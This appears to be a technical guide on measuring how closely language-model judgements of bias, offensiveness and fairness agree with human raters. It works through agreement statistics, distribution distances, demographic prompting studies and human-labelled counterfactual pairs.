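Suppose people rate the bias of five chatbot replies as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, and a model rates them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. But the model rates every reply two points too high, and alpha is only 0.40. If a reply fails at 4 points or more, people would fail two replies and the model would fail four. Correlation is enough if the auditor only needs an order, for example to decide which 50 of 1,000 replies a person should read first, but not if a decision depends on the score itself.

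| Measure | Suitable when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Labels are about equally common | High by chance when one label is rare |
| Cohen's kappa | Two judges use unordered labels | Varies with how common each label is |
| Weighted kappa | Two judges use ordered labels | Depends on the chosen weights |
| Fleiss' kappa | A panel rates every item equally often | Hides one unusual rater |
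| Krippendorff's alpha | Ratings are missing or numerical | Depends on the chosen distance |
| Rank correlation | Only the order matters | Ignores scores that are all too high or too low |

None of these measures has a natural pass mark. *Statistically Significant Results* cites 0.60 as an industry standard for kappa and adds that many texts recommend 0.80. A better guide is how well people agree with one another on the same items. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 annotation studies with language models. In the seven studies with the more reliable human ratings, alpha between people averaged 0.61, and all the models except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against people. In the other seven, alpha between people averaged only 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. An alpha of 0.40 would therefore be poor in the first group but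 above the human average in the second.

High human agreement doesn't guarantee that a model will do well, though. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026), human coders had a kappa of 0.92 on whether a text described people singing in synchrony. The models' average F1 score on that feature was 0.57. For a yes-or-no label, F1 is the same as positive agreement.

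### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

All these measures count matches regardless of whether the answers are correct. If the auditor has a separate standard of correctness, such as a written policy or an expert panel's decision, they can also check whether the model and ordinary raters make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes can be a problem when a person reviews the model's decisions, because the reviewer is likely to miss mistakes they would also make.

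#### Error consistency

*Error consistency*, the measure that Geirhos and colleagues adapted from kappa, replaces each answer with "right" or "wrong" and then applies kappa's formula. If the two judges have accuracies $p_a$ and $p_b$, the chance that they are right or wrong together is

$$p_e = p_a p_b + (1-p_a)(1-p_b)$$

Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80% of items, and are both right or both wrong on 76%. If their errors were independent, that second figure would be 0.64 + 0.04 = 68%, so error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. They are both wrong on 8 of every 100 items, compared with about 4 expected by chance.

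Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) give a more intuitive interpretation of this number in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two judges are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share of results that one would have to copy from the other, with the rest independent, to produce the observed overlap. In the example, the model behaves as if it copied whether the person was right or wrong on a quarter of the items.

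This interpretation doesn't hold when the accuracies differ, because a strong model can look unlike people simply by making fewer mistakes. If the person is right 80% of the time and the model 95%, error consistency can't exceed 0.35, even if the person also makes all of the model's mistakes. It is always 0 if only one of them is perfect, and undefined if both are.

For comparing several models, Klein and colleagues recommend items that people get right about half the time, because error consistency then equals the copied share whatever the models' accuracies. They generally advise aiming for about 75% accuracy, staying below 90%, and collecting at least 1,000 answers per judge. In their simulations, the 95% confidence interval is still about 0.2 wide with 400 answers. Even careful laboratory studies can collect fewer than 1,000. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) collected 11,400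 answers about distorted images from 19 people, or 600 each.

#### Misclassification agreement and class-level error similarity

Two judges can get the same item wrong in different ways. For example, one judge might call a threatening comment an insult while the other calls it harmless. Error consistency treats this as a shared mistake. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures that depend on which wrong answer each judge gave.

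*Misclassification agreement* is Cohen's kappa computed only on the items that both judges get wrong. Suppose both are wrong on 20 comments and give the same wrong label to 14 of them, an agreement of 70%. If each judge used one label 10 times, a second 6 times and a third 4 times, chance agreement is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38%, and misclassification agreement is (0.70 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38) = 0.52. The measure needs at least three labels, because two judges who are both wrong on a yes-or-no question must have given the same answer.

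*Class-level error similarity* compares the overall pattern of mistakes, so the judges don't need to have seen the same items. The auditor computes it in four steps:

1. For each correct label, count how often each judge gave each wrong label instead.
2. Add a small constant to the counts, so that rare mistakes don't produce zeros, and turn them into two distributions.
3. Measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions, which is 0 when they are identical.
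4. Multiply each divergence by the number of mistakes on that label, add up the results to get a distance $D$, and compute the similarity as $1/(1+D)$.

The last step of the formula, as Xu and colleagues print it, uses raw counts, so the result depends on the size of the test. A divergence of 0.1 gives a similarity of 0.17 with 50 mistakes and 0.09 with 100, even though the pattern of mistakes is the same. Auditors should compare these scores only between tests with similar numbers of mistakes.

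### Evidence for the error measures

Most of the evidence comes from vision. Xu and colleagues tested the measures on 14 sets of distorted images with human answers, a set of difficult photographs and two sets of kitchen videos. Errors were most similar between two models and least similar between a person and a model. Error consistency and misclassification agreement often diverged. On heavily distorted images, two judges could get the same pictures wrong but give quite different wrong answers.

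The researchers also found that models with similar errors tended to have similar internal activity. But they could only compare models with each other, because they had no matching data on people's brains. Their result therefore doesn't establish that a model with human-like errors processes information the way people do.

Klein and colleagues reanalysed an earlier comparison of 52 vision models with people, and their results supported its main finding that people's errors were more consistent with each other's than with the models'. The ranking of the models was much less certain, and every model's confidence interval overlapped with a neighbour's.

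The choice of test items can change the ranking too. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted distorted images by how much less accurate people were on them than on clear images. They discarded the images on which people did no better than chance, and divided each model's similarity to people by people's similarity to one another. On mildly distorted images, the errors of convolutional networks (an older design that processes small patches of a picture) were more human-like than those of vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. On severely distorted images, the order reversed. Models trained on both images and text were the most consistently human-like, but no model was nearly as similar to people as people were to one another.

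An auditor could do the same with text, grouping comments by how often ordinary raters get them right, scoring each group separately, and leaving out comments on which people are guessing.

For text, there is less evidence, and it comes mostly from reasoning problems. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) changed single words in everyday problems and found that people and models often failed on the same versions. For example, both could work out when soup would get warmer but did badly on whether soup left on a table would get colder. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared errors on 56 tasks that both people and models sometimes got wrong. People and models made similar kinds of errors, but the order effects seen in people were weaker and less consistent in the models.

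*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) uses a method that is easy to reuse. Whenever a model answered one of 3,202 multiple-choice questions wrongly, the researchers checked whether it had picked the wrong option that students pick most often. With four options, a random wrong answer would match a third of the time, so an auditor should compare the match rate with one third rather than zero.

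Agreement between several models is weak evidence that they are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If three models all disagree with the human raters, the models may share a mistake.

These text studies use questions with known answers. Fairness judgements often have none, so researchers have to use plain agreement instead.

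### A test on judgements of fair division

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han and colleagues used puzzles about sharing pirate treasure. In each puzzle, four pirates divide ten objects, and the participant learns how much each object is worth to them. The 150 participants, mostly from the United States and Canada, each answered ten of 372 different questions. Some saw only their own share, while others saw everyone's. Each question was about either accepting the share or swapping it.

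The researchers paired each person with a run of each model on the same ten questions. During a run, the model could refer back to its earlier answers. *Pointwise accuracy* is the percentage of the model's answers that match those of the paired person. *Modal accuracy* is the percentage of questions for which the model's most common answer matches people's most common answer.

| Model | Pointwise accuracy | Modal accuracy |
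|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-14B | 67% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 63% | 82% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62% | 73% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 61% | 68% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 60% | 69% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% | 60% |

The three advanced reasoning models, GPT-5.6-Terra, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all scored below Phi-4-14B, the smallest model in the table.

Neither measure corrects for chance, so a model that gives nearly the same answer every time can appear to agree partly with people. One type of puzzle gave the participant a *maximin share*, which is worth at least as much as they could guarantee themselves by dividing the objects into four piles and taking the worst. People judged 46% of these shares fair. Gemini-2.5-Pro judged 1 in 300 fair, so it matches about 54% of people's verdicts just because people answered "unfair" that often. Its kappa on these puzzles would be close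 to 0, like that of the model that flags no comments.

Agreement was highest in the clear cases. Han and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the answers from all versions of the puzzle. For the version that showed people only their own share, they estimated that Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with people 94% of the time when the share was worth at least half the treasure, and 37% of the time for maximin shares. They link this to consensus, since people also agree with each other most on very large and very small shares.

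Consensus can't fully explain this, however. A separate analysis of that version alone estimated that people accepted 87% of the maximin shares, while Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted almost none. People largely agreed with each other, and the model applied a stricter standard. GPT-5.6-Terra was more lenient than people on *envy-free* divisions, in which nobody values another pirate's share above their own. It accepted all of them, while people accepted 81%.

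The researchers also fine-tuned two models on 1,190 of the human answers to make them more human-like, then tested them on 310 answers to puzzles that were not in the training data. Phi-4-14B's pointwise accuracy rose from 46% to 73%. But on the questions about whether a share was acceptable when everyone's shares were visible, it switched from mostly answering "no" to always answering "yes". It had copied the most common answer without learning to tell fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma-3-27B's accuracy fell from 56% to 50%, with drops of more than 40 points on the questions about swapping.

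Comparing a model with a baseline that always gives people's most common answer to each question exposes this kind of imitation. On the test puzzles, that baseline would have scored 81%, more than either fine-tuned model. The 81% is somewhat inflated because each question had only about four human answers, and the baseline is scored against the same answers used to choose it. If four people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, their most common answer would still match 69% of their answers on average.

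Han and colleagues recommend reporting agreement separately for cases with and without human consensus. The example of maximin shares suggests also reporting how often people and the model each accept a share, because two judges with different standards can still agree on all the easy cases.

### The misalignment rate for social bias

Liu and Chu (2025), in *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, use a simpler score. They gave 12 models scenarios that four existing datasets treat as biased and asked whether each one was biased. The *misalignment rate* is the share that the model calls unbiased:

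$$\text{misalignment rate} = \frac{\text{biased scenarios that the model calls unbiased}}{\text{all biased scenarios}}$$

If a model calls 12 of 200 such scenarios unbiased, its rate is 6%. Average rates ranged from 3% for DeepSeek-R1 to 33% for Llama3.1-8B. Larger models were not reliably better. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate was 4% for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), 11% for the 14-billion model and 6% for the 72-billion model.

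The models missed bias more often when it was less obviously harmful. In one dataset, a scenario counts as biased if someone picks a person from a stereotyped group without enough information to choose. Models were better at recognising the bias when the question was negative, such as who was uncomfortable using a phone, than when it was about who was helping someone to learn. They also did better when the answer fitted a harmful stereotype about a disadvantaged group than when it went against one.

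The main weakness of the misalignment rate is that every scenario in the test is biased, so a model that calls everything biased gets a perfect score of 0%. The low rates of the smallest models are therefore hard to interpret, since these models may recognise bias well or may just say "biased" very readily. Kappa can't distinguish the two, because it is 0 or undefined when either judge uses only one label. The auditor needs to add scenarios that people consider unbiased and report how often the model wrongly calls them biased.

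The human reference is also indirect. The labels come from the rules and annotations of the original datasets, which are all in English. For two of the datasets, GPT-4o expanded short samples into the scenarios that the models judged.

Liu and Chu also took the scenarios that each model had correctly called biased, added misleading instructions meant to push it towards the opposite answer, and counted how often it changed its verdict to "unbiased". Under one kind of instruction, Llama3.1-70B did so in 22% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in about 0.5%. Llama3.1-8B changed its verdict in fewer than 3% of cases, but it refused to answer in 51%, so its low figure is not good evidence of robustness. An auditor who runs such a test should count refusals separately from unchanged verdicts.

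## Scoring agreement with the spread of human answers and with each group

An auditor who has kept every rater's answer can compare the model with the full distribution of those answers, both overall and within each group of raters.

An average is no substitute for that distribution. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, give the example of a Reddit comment about politicians who tell women what to do with their bodies. Four men and four women rated it on five steps, from "not offensive at all" (1) to "very offensive" (5):

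| Raters | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both groups' ratings average 2.5, but the men all chose one of two neighbouring ratings, while two women found the comment harmless and one found it very offensive. If the auditor compared only averages, any model would look equally close to both groups.

### Two ways to compare distributions

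*Earth mover's distance* (EMD) is the probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves. On an ordered scale of $K$ steps, the auditor can compute it from running totals:

$$\text{EMD}(p,q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} |P_k - Q_k|$$

$P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the shares of each distribution that fall on the first $k$ steps. For the men, the running totals over the first four steps are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. For the women, they are 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The absolute differences are 0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to a distance of 1.0, the same as if every rater in one group had moved one step.

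The largest possible distance is $K-1$, when one group all choose the bottom step and the other all choose the top. Dividing by this maximum gives a similarity score between 0 and 1:

$$s(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\text{EMD}(p,q)}{K-1}$$

For the men and women, it is 1 − 1.0/4 = 0.75.

*Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) compares each distribution with their midpoint $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

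The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. In the example, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.25, 0.375, 0, 0.125). The first sum, for the men, is 0.71, the second, for the women, is 0.60, and the divergence is their average, 0.66. Using the midpoint keeps the divergence finite. The simpler Kullback-Leibler divergence compares $p$ with $q$ directly, and becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that even one person chose.

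The main difference between the two measures is that JSD ignores the order of the answers. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale, one model always answers "a fair amount", and another always answers "not at all". The JSD is 1 for both models, but the EMD similarity is 0.67 for the first and 0 for the second. EMD therefore suits ratings, and JSD suits unordered labels such as "insult", "threat" and "spam".

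Some papers use the square root of the divergence, called Jensen-Shannon distance, and "JSD" can stand for either. It means the divergence in *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with Asian public opinion, and the distance in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). For the four men and four women, one minus the divergence is 0.34, one minus the distance is 0.19, and the EMD similarity is 0.75. An audit report needs to give the formula, because "similarity" could mean any of these.

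### Representativeness and steerability

The EMD similarity score comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They compared the answers of nine language models with those of the American public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups, using 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys on subjects from guns to privacy. For each question, they used the probabilities that the model's next word would be "A", "B" and so on as its response distribution. They compared refusals separately.

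They defined two scores. *Representativeness* is the average similarity between the model's distribution and a population's when the prompt contains only the question:

$$R_g = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} s(p_q,\, h_{q,g})$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions, $p_q$ is the model's distribution and $h_{q,g}$ is the distribution of population $g$. *Steerability* is the same average when the prompt also describes a member of the group, for example a Democrat. Santurkar and colleagues tried three ways of describing the person and kept the best score for each question. This makes steerability somewhat optimistic, because picking the best description requires already knowing the group's answers.

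All 60 groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained on human feedback, scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.66 with very conservative people. The older model ada, which had no such training, scored between 0.79 and 0.82 with every ideological group. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. That was often the most common answer among liberals and moderates, but on those questions the model gave almost no probability to the answers that other people in those groups chose. Describing a group in the prompt modestly improved most models' scores but left the differences between groups in place.

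These models are long out of date, but the scores are still used. Santurkar and colleagues intended the scores for finding groups that a model misrepresents. They warned against treating them as a target, since a model that matched people perfectly would also reproduce their prejudices.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to countries. They asked a model built by Anthropic 2,556 questions from two international surveys and scored its agreement with each country as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. Its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers closest to those of people who speak those languages.

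Asking the model how someone from a given country would respond brought its answers closer to that country's, but a higher average similarity can hide stereotyped answers to individual questions. For example, about 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable and 42% called it acceptable. By default, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When the prompt mentioned Russia, it gave "unacceptable" 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%.

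### How a group gap becomes a fairness measure

Once each group has a score, the auditor can subtract one score from another to get the group gap. If a toxicity filter has a similarity of 0.85 to white readers' judgements and 0.78 to Black readers', the gap is 0.07. The gap measures fairness if the auditor believes the filter should match both groups' judgements of toxicity equally well. A large gap suggests one group more often sees harmless comments removed or offensive ones left up.

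Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *NLPositionality*, compare groups by correlation. They recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries through a website where people take part in studies to learn about themselves. The volunteers judged whether 300 actions were socially acceptable and whether 300 texts were hate speech, though each person judged only some of the items. The method has three steps:

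1. Average the ratings that each group gave to each item.
2. Compute Pearson's correlation between those averages and the model's predictions across all the items.
3. Rank the groups by correlation.

GPT-4's predictions of social acceptability correlated at 0.71 with native English speakers' ratings and at 0.64 with other people's. On both social acceptability and hate speech, the datasets and models mostly agreed best with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Rewire, a commercial hate speech detector, correlated at 0.56 with white raters and 0.36 with Black raters, while GPT-4's correlations on hate speech were 0.38 and 0.37. Perspective API, the toxicity detector that Sap and colleagues also studied, correlated less with white raters (0.29) than with raters of any other ethnic group.

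The gap for Rewire is hard to interpret because white volunteers gave 1,831 hate speech ratings, about six per text, while Black volunteers gave 287, about one per text. An average based on one person is noisier, which tends to lower the correlation. But this noise can't easily explain why Rewire's gap is so much larger than GPT-4's, because both were compared with the same ratings. Like any correlation, the method doesn't detect when ratings are all too harsh by the same amount. Because it uses averages, it would also treat the four men and four women as having given the same answer.

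An auditor comparing many groups needs a single figure for the differences between them. *CultureBank* (2024), a collection of cultural knowledge for training models, computes a similarity score for each country and reports how much the scores vary across countries. Low variation means the model represents the countries about equally well, but it could represent them all badly. A model that scores 0.60 for every country has no variation, but a model that scores between 0.80 and 0.85 represents every country better. The auditor should therefore report each group's score alongside the variation.

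A perfect score for every group is often impossible. The men and women in the Reddit example are 1.0 apart, so any single prediction's distances to the two groups add up to at least 1.0, and its average similarity to them can't exceed 0.875. A prediction halfway between the groups reaches that limit, with a score of 0.875 for each group and no gap between the two scores.

### Demographic prompts in 23 models

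Auditors and developers who lack raters from a group sometimes prompt a model to judge as a member of that group would, such as a Black woman. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this with 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They included 11 pairs, each with a *base* model, trained only to continue text, and an *instruction-tuned* version, trained further to follow requests. The remaining model came only in an instruction-tuned version.

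The human reference consisted of 43,402 ratings by 971 people, about six for each of 7,210 texts. The raters had judged the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of workplace emails and the intimacy of tweets, all on a five-point scale. The researchers computed the EMD similarity between each model's probabilities for the five answers and each group's distribution of ratings.

#### Without a demographic prompt

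All the base models and most of the tuned ones matched white raters more closely than Black and Asian raters. The average gap between white and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned models. On a five-step scale, a gap of 0.089 is equivalent to moving 36% of the probability one step further from Black raters' answers. But much of the base models' gap comes from unequal numbers of raters, so its size is weak evidence about the models.

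When the researchers pooled the three tasks, every model was closest to college-educated raters. The gap between men and women was below 0.01. For offensiveness alone, the tuned models' average gap between white and Black raters fell to 0.023, and three of the twelve models did not match white raters more closely than Black raters.

#### With a demographic prompt

The researchers then added a profile to the prompt with one or two facts about the rater's gender, age, race or education. They measured the effect of the profile on the similarity to that group:

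$$\Delta s = s(\text{with profile},\, \text{group}) - s(\text{without profile},\, \text{group})$$

For the Reddit comment, describing a man in the prompt raised the similarity between Llama 70B's answers and the men's answers from 0.76 to 0.91. Describing a woman raised the similarity to the women's answers only from 0.64 to 0.67. When the prompt described a woman, the model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all", while half of the women gave that answer.

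Across all the texts, profiles improved 10 of the 11 base models. They helped 5 of the 12 tuned models, made almost no difference to 2 and hurt 5, so the average effect was close to zero. But they moved the tuned models' answers slightly closer to those of white people and men, and further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. The largest loss for a single attribute was 0.033, for Black raters, which means tuned models matched Black raters better when given no demographic information than when asked to answer as a Black person.

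The loss was largest for offensiveness, at 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black women. No minority group had a loss on politeness. Larger tuned models matched people better overall, but size was almost uncorrelated with the effect of a profile (0.016).

To find out why, the researchers compared two shifts: how far each group's average rating differed from that of all raters, and how far the profile moved the models' average. For tuned models and offensiveness, on a scale from 0 to 1, the shifts were:

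| Profile | Real difference of the group | Shift in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |

The models exaggerated the difference for Black raters by about half. They also produced a difference for women that hardly exists in the human ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the profile leads the models to apply a stereotype of who takes offence.

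An auditor who looked only at the gain in similarity, $\Delta s$, could also mistake the correction of a general error for an understanding of the group. Asian raters found the emails less polite than other raters did, yet an Asian profile raised the tuned models' politeness ratings. The models had been rating the emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 against 0.58), so almost any increase brought them closer to everyone's ratings. Only 5 of the 11 profiles moved the politeness ratings in the direction in which the group differed.

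The losses persisted when the researchers rewrote the profile as an interview in which the rater describes themselves, and the effect on tuned models became negative for all 16 groups. The results cover three English-language tasks and no closed commercial model, so they may not hold for the strongest current systems. They still give auditors good reason to recruit people from a group rather than simulate them, or at least to check simulated ratings against real ones from that group.

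### Other causes of a group gap

A gap in agreement between groups can appear even if the model treats them alike. The number of raters, the choice of groups, the shape of the model's distribution and the way the auditor obtains that distribution can all produce or hide a gap.

#### Few raters in a group

Suppose white and Black raters split the same way on a comment, with half of each group choosing step 2 and half choosing step 3, and the model predicts this split perfectly. With many white raters, the model's similarity to them is 1. If only one Black rater judged the comment, the reference for Black raters puts 100% on a single step, and the similarity is 0.875. The auditor would report a gap of 0.125, larger than the base models' 0.089, even though the two groups hold the same views.

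Occhipinti and colleagues controlled for this by keeping one random rating per group for each text, recomputing the gaps, and averaging over 20 such draws. The base models' gaps shrank substantially, and some changed direction. The tuned models' race gaps also shrank but kept their direction in every model. The researchers therefore draw conclusions from the order of the groups, not the size of the gaps.

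Another control is to shuffle the group labels. The auditor repeatedly reassigns raters at random to groups of the same sizes as the originals and recomputes the gap each time. If the real gap is no larger than most of the shuffled ones, it could be due to chance or unequal group sizes. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, use random groups in a similar way to test whether a characteristic such as gender explains why raters split into camps. They found that reliable estimates take up to 20 raters per comment, compared with the usual three to five.

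The number of raters needed also depends on what the auditor wants to measure. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026), researchers trained models on response distributions for a task with three possible labels. About ten raters per item gave most of the possible improvement in matching those distributions, but learning which items people disagree about most took more raters.

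#### Flat and sharp predictions

A model can score well without any knowledge of the text or the group. The next table compares two fixed predictions with the men's and women's ratings of the Reddit comment:

| Prediction | Similarity to men | Similarity to women |
|---|---|---|
| 20% on each step | 0.775 | 0.850 |
| 100% on step 2 | 0.875 | 0.625 |

The flat prediction appears to favour the women, whose answers are more spread out, while the sharp one appears to favour the men, who nearly agree with each other. The flat prediction is also closer to the men's answers than the women's real answers are (0.75).

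This problem affects the early survey results. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models and averaged the answers over different orders of the options. The models' answer distributions were closer to uniform than to those of any human population in the comparison. As a result, each model seemed to agree best with the groups whose answers were most evenly spread.

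The same pattern appeared when they repeated the analysis with the surveys and scores of Santurkar and colleagues and of Durmus and colleagues. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models agreed best with moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics, and represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. Within their categories, the groups that the models matched best have the answers closest to uniform, and the poorly represented groups have the answers furthest from it. The original finding may therefore reflect how evenly the groups' answers were spread more than whose opinions the models had learned.

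Sharp predictions cause the opposite problem. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) tested whether GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers differed significantly from people's for each question and group. On the questions that divided people most, the model's answers differed significantly from those of nearly every group.

The first control is to score a uniform guess as if it were another model. The second is *mode accuracy*, Han and colleagues' modal accuracy computed for each group from the model's most probable answers. Mode accuracy ignores the rest of the distribution, but it is a useful check on EMD because spreading the probability more evenly doesn't improve it. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, the base models' group gaps largely closed under mode accuracy, while the tuned models' race gaps remained and mostly grew. The base models still gained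 from demographic profiles under mode accuracy, so that gain did not come merely from flatter predictions.

#### Token probabilities and written answers

The auditor also has to decide what counts as the model's distribution. Most of these studies use the probabilities of the first token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that in instruction-tuned models these probabilities often don't match the answer the model then writes. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that the written answers were more stable than the first-token probabilities when the researchers altered the question.

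Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three ways of obtaining a distribution of answers from a model. They scored each by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, so lower is better. A uniform guess scored 0.363. GPT-4 did worse than that when they used its token probabilities (0.550), but better when it wrote a sequence of 30 simulated answers (0.278) or stated the percentages directly (0.229).

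Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't reproduce the spread of human answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o descriptions of simulated survey respondents and asked each question 50 times. In 57% of cases, it gave the same answer every time. Pooled answers from 100 simulated people, one each, had a total variation distance of 0.46 from the real survey results, compared with 0.22 when the model stated the distribution directly.

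Stated percentages measure a model's estimate of how people answer, which may differ from its own judgement. If a platform asks its model for one verdict per comment, the auditor should collect those written verdicts in the platform's format and score them with mode accuracy. Stated percentages are appropriate when the product is meant to estimate opinion. Occhipinti and colleagues found that the five answer options received at least 96.7% of the probability in every model, leaving at most 3.3% for refusals and other outputs. They did not compare the probabilities with written answers.

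#### Differences within a group

A label such as "women" or "Russians" covers people who disagree with one another. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as one population is a simplification, and Santy and colleagues say the same about demographic groups. A response distribution records the disagreement but doesn't show who gave which answer.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos measure such splits with a score that is 0 when the answers have a single peak and approaches 1 when there are separate peaks of similar height. The auditor starts from the most common answer, moves outwards in both directions, finds the largest rise from one step to the next, and divides it by the height of the main peak. In the Reddit example, half of the women chose step 1, nobody chose step 2 and a quarter chose step 3. The largest rise is 0.25, so the women's score is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, while the men's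 is 0. With only four women, one different answer could change the score a lot, but a similar result with 40 women would be a reason to look for subgroups.

Comparing models with narrower groups of people can reveal differences that are missed with broad groups. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) grouped raters by a combination of age, gender and region, and tested which groups' judgements on content moderation were closest to those of language models. For models profiled on three of its datasets, the closest group was women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania, and the furthest was men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa. On another dataset, the closest groups varied by model.

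Each extra characteristic leaves fewer raters per group, which brings back the first problem, so Occhipinti and colleagues stopped at two. Some disagreement may not follow any recorded characteristic. In two datasets with about five raters per comment, Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found comments on which the raters remained split however the researchers grouped them. An auditor can choose the groups in advance from the people the product affects, recruit enough raters in each, and publish each group's score with the number of raters and the spread of their answers.

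## Asking people which changes to a text should not matter

The *flip rate* is the share of text edits that change the model's answer. Tests of counterfactual fairness and robustness usually treat every changed answer as a failure, which makes sense only if the original and edited texts should get the same answer.

In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) ran both kinds of test with one procedure. They replaced one word in a film review, either with a synonym or with the name of another group, and recorded how the predicted sentiment changed. In one example, replacing "bad" with "unhealthy" in a phrase about a high school production changed the prediction from negative to positive. Their list counts the two words as synonyms, but "an unhealthy high school production" hardly makes sense, so it's unclear what the right prediction would be.

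Whether two versions of a text should get the same answer depends on the decision being made, which is one reason a word list can't settle it. Two biographies that differ only in gender should get the same treatment from an employer, but not necessarily from a dating site. Before running the test, an auditor can ask people whether a change should matter.

### Which swaps a moderator should treat alike

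Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, developed a way to ask people which changes to a text should not matter in comment moderation. They use a film review to show why this is needed. "I don't like this movie. It is so old" is a harmless complaint, but replacing "old" with "gay" turns it into an insult that should get a different verdict.

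Their method has four steps:

1. **Generate pairs.** The researchers took real comments that mention a group and produced versions about another group. They did this with word lists, with a model trained to replace the words that signal a group, and by asking the language model GPT-3 to rewrite the comment. This gave them 100,000 candidate pairs.
2. **Ask people.** Crowdworkers saw both comments and said whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one of them.
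3. **Learn a similarity function.** The researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict from a pair of comments whether people would want equal treatment.
4. **Choose the next pairs to label.** The researchers picked the 1,000 pairs on which the function was least certain, asked people about them and retrained the function. They did this six times. The technique is called *active learning*, and it saves money because people don't spend time on pairs that the function can already classify.

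The workers could choose from four answers: the two comments must get the same treatment, deleting A would require deleting B but not the reverse, deleting B would require deleting A but not the reverse, or treating them differently would be fine either way. Only the first answer counted as "similar". The one-way answers suit cases like the film review, since anyone who deletes the "old" version should also delete the "gay" version. An auditor who keeps these answers also learns which version people consider worse.

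Pilot studies attracted many bots and careless workers, so the researchers required workers to get nine out of ten easy pairs right before starting and to write an explanation for one answer in each batch.

#### What the workers accepted

In one study, nine workers judged each of 720 pairs that swapped men and women, Black and white people, or Christians and Muslims. The majority wanted equal treatment for 94% to 98% of the pairs, depending on how the researchers generated them. In another, five workers judged each of 500 pairs drawn at random from the generated pairs, and the majority accepted 78.8%. In their summary, Dorner and colleagues say that workers agreed with more than 75% of the proposed pairs.

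The lower figure is probably due to the wider range of swaps. The random pairs could replace a gender with a religion, for example by changing "You boys don't go fishing" to "You Hindus don't go fishing". Workers often rejected such pairs because the second version can sound mocking. Word lists also produced some absurd pairs, such as "white house" and "black house".

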